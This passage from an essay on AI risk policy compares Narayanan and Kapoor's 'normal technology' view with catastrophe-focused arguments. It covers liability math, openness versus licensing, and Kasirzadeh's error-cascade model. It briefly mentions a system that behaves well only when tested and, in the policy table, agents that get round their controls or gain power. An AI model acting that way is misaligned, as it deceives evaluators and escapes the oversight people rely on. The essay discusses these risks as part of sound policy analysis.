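This is a good answer to fears about a machine that takes instructions too literally, but it is less reassuring about a system that behaves well only when it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it. Their confidence in slow adoption has also held up poorly in at least one field. They wrote in April 2025 that they had seen no rapid adoption of AI for consequential tasks, and within a year the US military was using it to select targets on a large scale.

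In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor mainly recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether it will be used for marketing or for stealing passwords, so they would put most of the effort against phishing into email filters and secure browsers. They would also screen orders for the materials needed to make biological weapons. They oppose "nonproliferation", limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on models that anyone can download.

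In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) concludes that AI's risks are not normal, because dangerous abilities can emerge that even the developers did not expect. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments could control nuclear weapons partly because enriched uranium is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and downloadable models are only months behind the best ones, so restrictions would gain a few months at most. But those months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used them to fix their software, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

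This dispute stems from a disagreement about how much weight to give an uncertain disaster. In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) criticises it for neglecting a basic principle of risk management: the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. A 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people means 8 million deaths on average. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound basis for such a probability, and that forecasters' estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Their objection is a good reason to distrust the figure of 8 million, but it doesn't justify treating the probability as zero.

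The two camps also make different forecasts. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin to improve itself in a loop that quickly overcomes the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, says his framework holds "unless and until" such a break occurs, and that people should take the possibility seriously. So evidence about how much AI speeds up AI research could change both camps' recommendations.

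### Measures that serve both purposes

Some measures would help with either danger. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) with the forecasters behind "AI 2027", a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years. They agreed that developers should disclose more, that independent auditors should examine their systems, and that AI should not control critical systems by itself. The table compares several measures, including some that would reduce one danger but might increase the other.

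| Measure | Present harms | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting of incidents | Shows which mistakes recur and whom they hurt | Reveals near misses, such as agents that get round their controls |
| Outside evaluation | Can test advice, bias and reliability | Can test hacking, deception and help with weapons |
| Liability | Makes companies pay, if victims can prove the cause | Helps less, because the damage could exceed what a company can pay |
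| No unsupervised control of critical systems | Prevents some accidents | Makes it harder for a system to gain power |
| Downloadable models and more competition | Spread power more widely | Put dangerous abilities beyond recall |
| Licences and limits on training | May entrench a few large companies | Leave fewer developers to watch and more time for tests |

Liability applies to both kinds of danger, but it can deter smaller harms better than catastrophes. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion. It could pay in full for $10 million of damage. But if it releases a system with a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, while the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion, because it can lose no more than it is worth. The threat of a lawsuit would therefore deter it far too little.

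Outside evaluation can address both kinds of danger only if someone pays for both kinds of test. An evaluator who spends six weeks checking whether a model can help make a virus won't discover that it gives bad advice about prescriptions. Evaluators' time is scarce, so the distraction charge has some force here.

The conflict over openness is harder to resolve. If only a few licensed companies may build powerful models, governments can monitor those companies more easily, but the companies gain the kind of power that Gebru fears. Many businesses would also depend on the same models and be exposed to the same flaws. Downloadable models reduce that dependence, but nobody can withdraw one that proves dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openness for now and want governments to be ready to change course.

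In May 2026 they noted that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research. They blame the government's difficulty in passing and carrying out ordinary policy. If they are right, ending the camps' quarrel would not by itself get those measures adopted.

### When small failures add up

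Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present harm can grow into catastrophe, whereas the distraction charge treats the two as separate subjects. In a "decisive" catastrophe, an extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster, as in the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky. In an "accumulative" one, smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions until a shock they could once have withstood causes a collapse from which people can't recover. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had already argued that present harms could make other threats to humanity worse.

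Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake media have destroyed trust, and household devices are full of security holes. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official announcements, governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

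Critics could say that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's societies depend on one another far more, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted the whole world. But the world recovered, so the example supports her claim about speed better than her claim about permanence. Narayanan and Kapoor think gradual harms of this kind are very serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

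Her story relies on attackers, but mistakes can spread without them. Kasirzadeh describes "error cascades", in which one system's wrong output becomes another's input. Suppose each error reaches *k* people or systems that might build on it, and each of them fails to notice it with probability *m*. Each error then leads to *R* = *km* further errors on average. If *R* is below 1, the expected total, including the original error, is

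1/(1 − *R*).

With *k* = 3, the total is 2.5 errors if checkers miss 20 per cent, 10 if they miss 30 per cent, and 100 if they miss 33 per cent. Above one-third, errors multiply until they have nowhere left to spread or somebody intervenes. Real organisations are less regular, and one alert official can stop a whole chain, as happened with the false report about the Chinese ship. But the calculation shows how a small decline in checking can cause a large increase in errors. Automation bias and deskilling could both cause such a decline, even if no machine pursues a goal of its own.

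A lack of functional understanding could therefore contribute to a catastrophe as well as to everyday harm, though nobody has shown that real errors are close to the point where they would multiply. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of the most advanced systems, and separate bodies that monitor different sectors and share what they find. Sharing would matter most when many organisations use the same model. A hospital regulator and an electricity regulator might each record a minor fault, and they would not discover that both faults had the same source unless they compared records.
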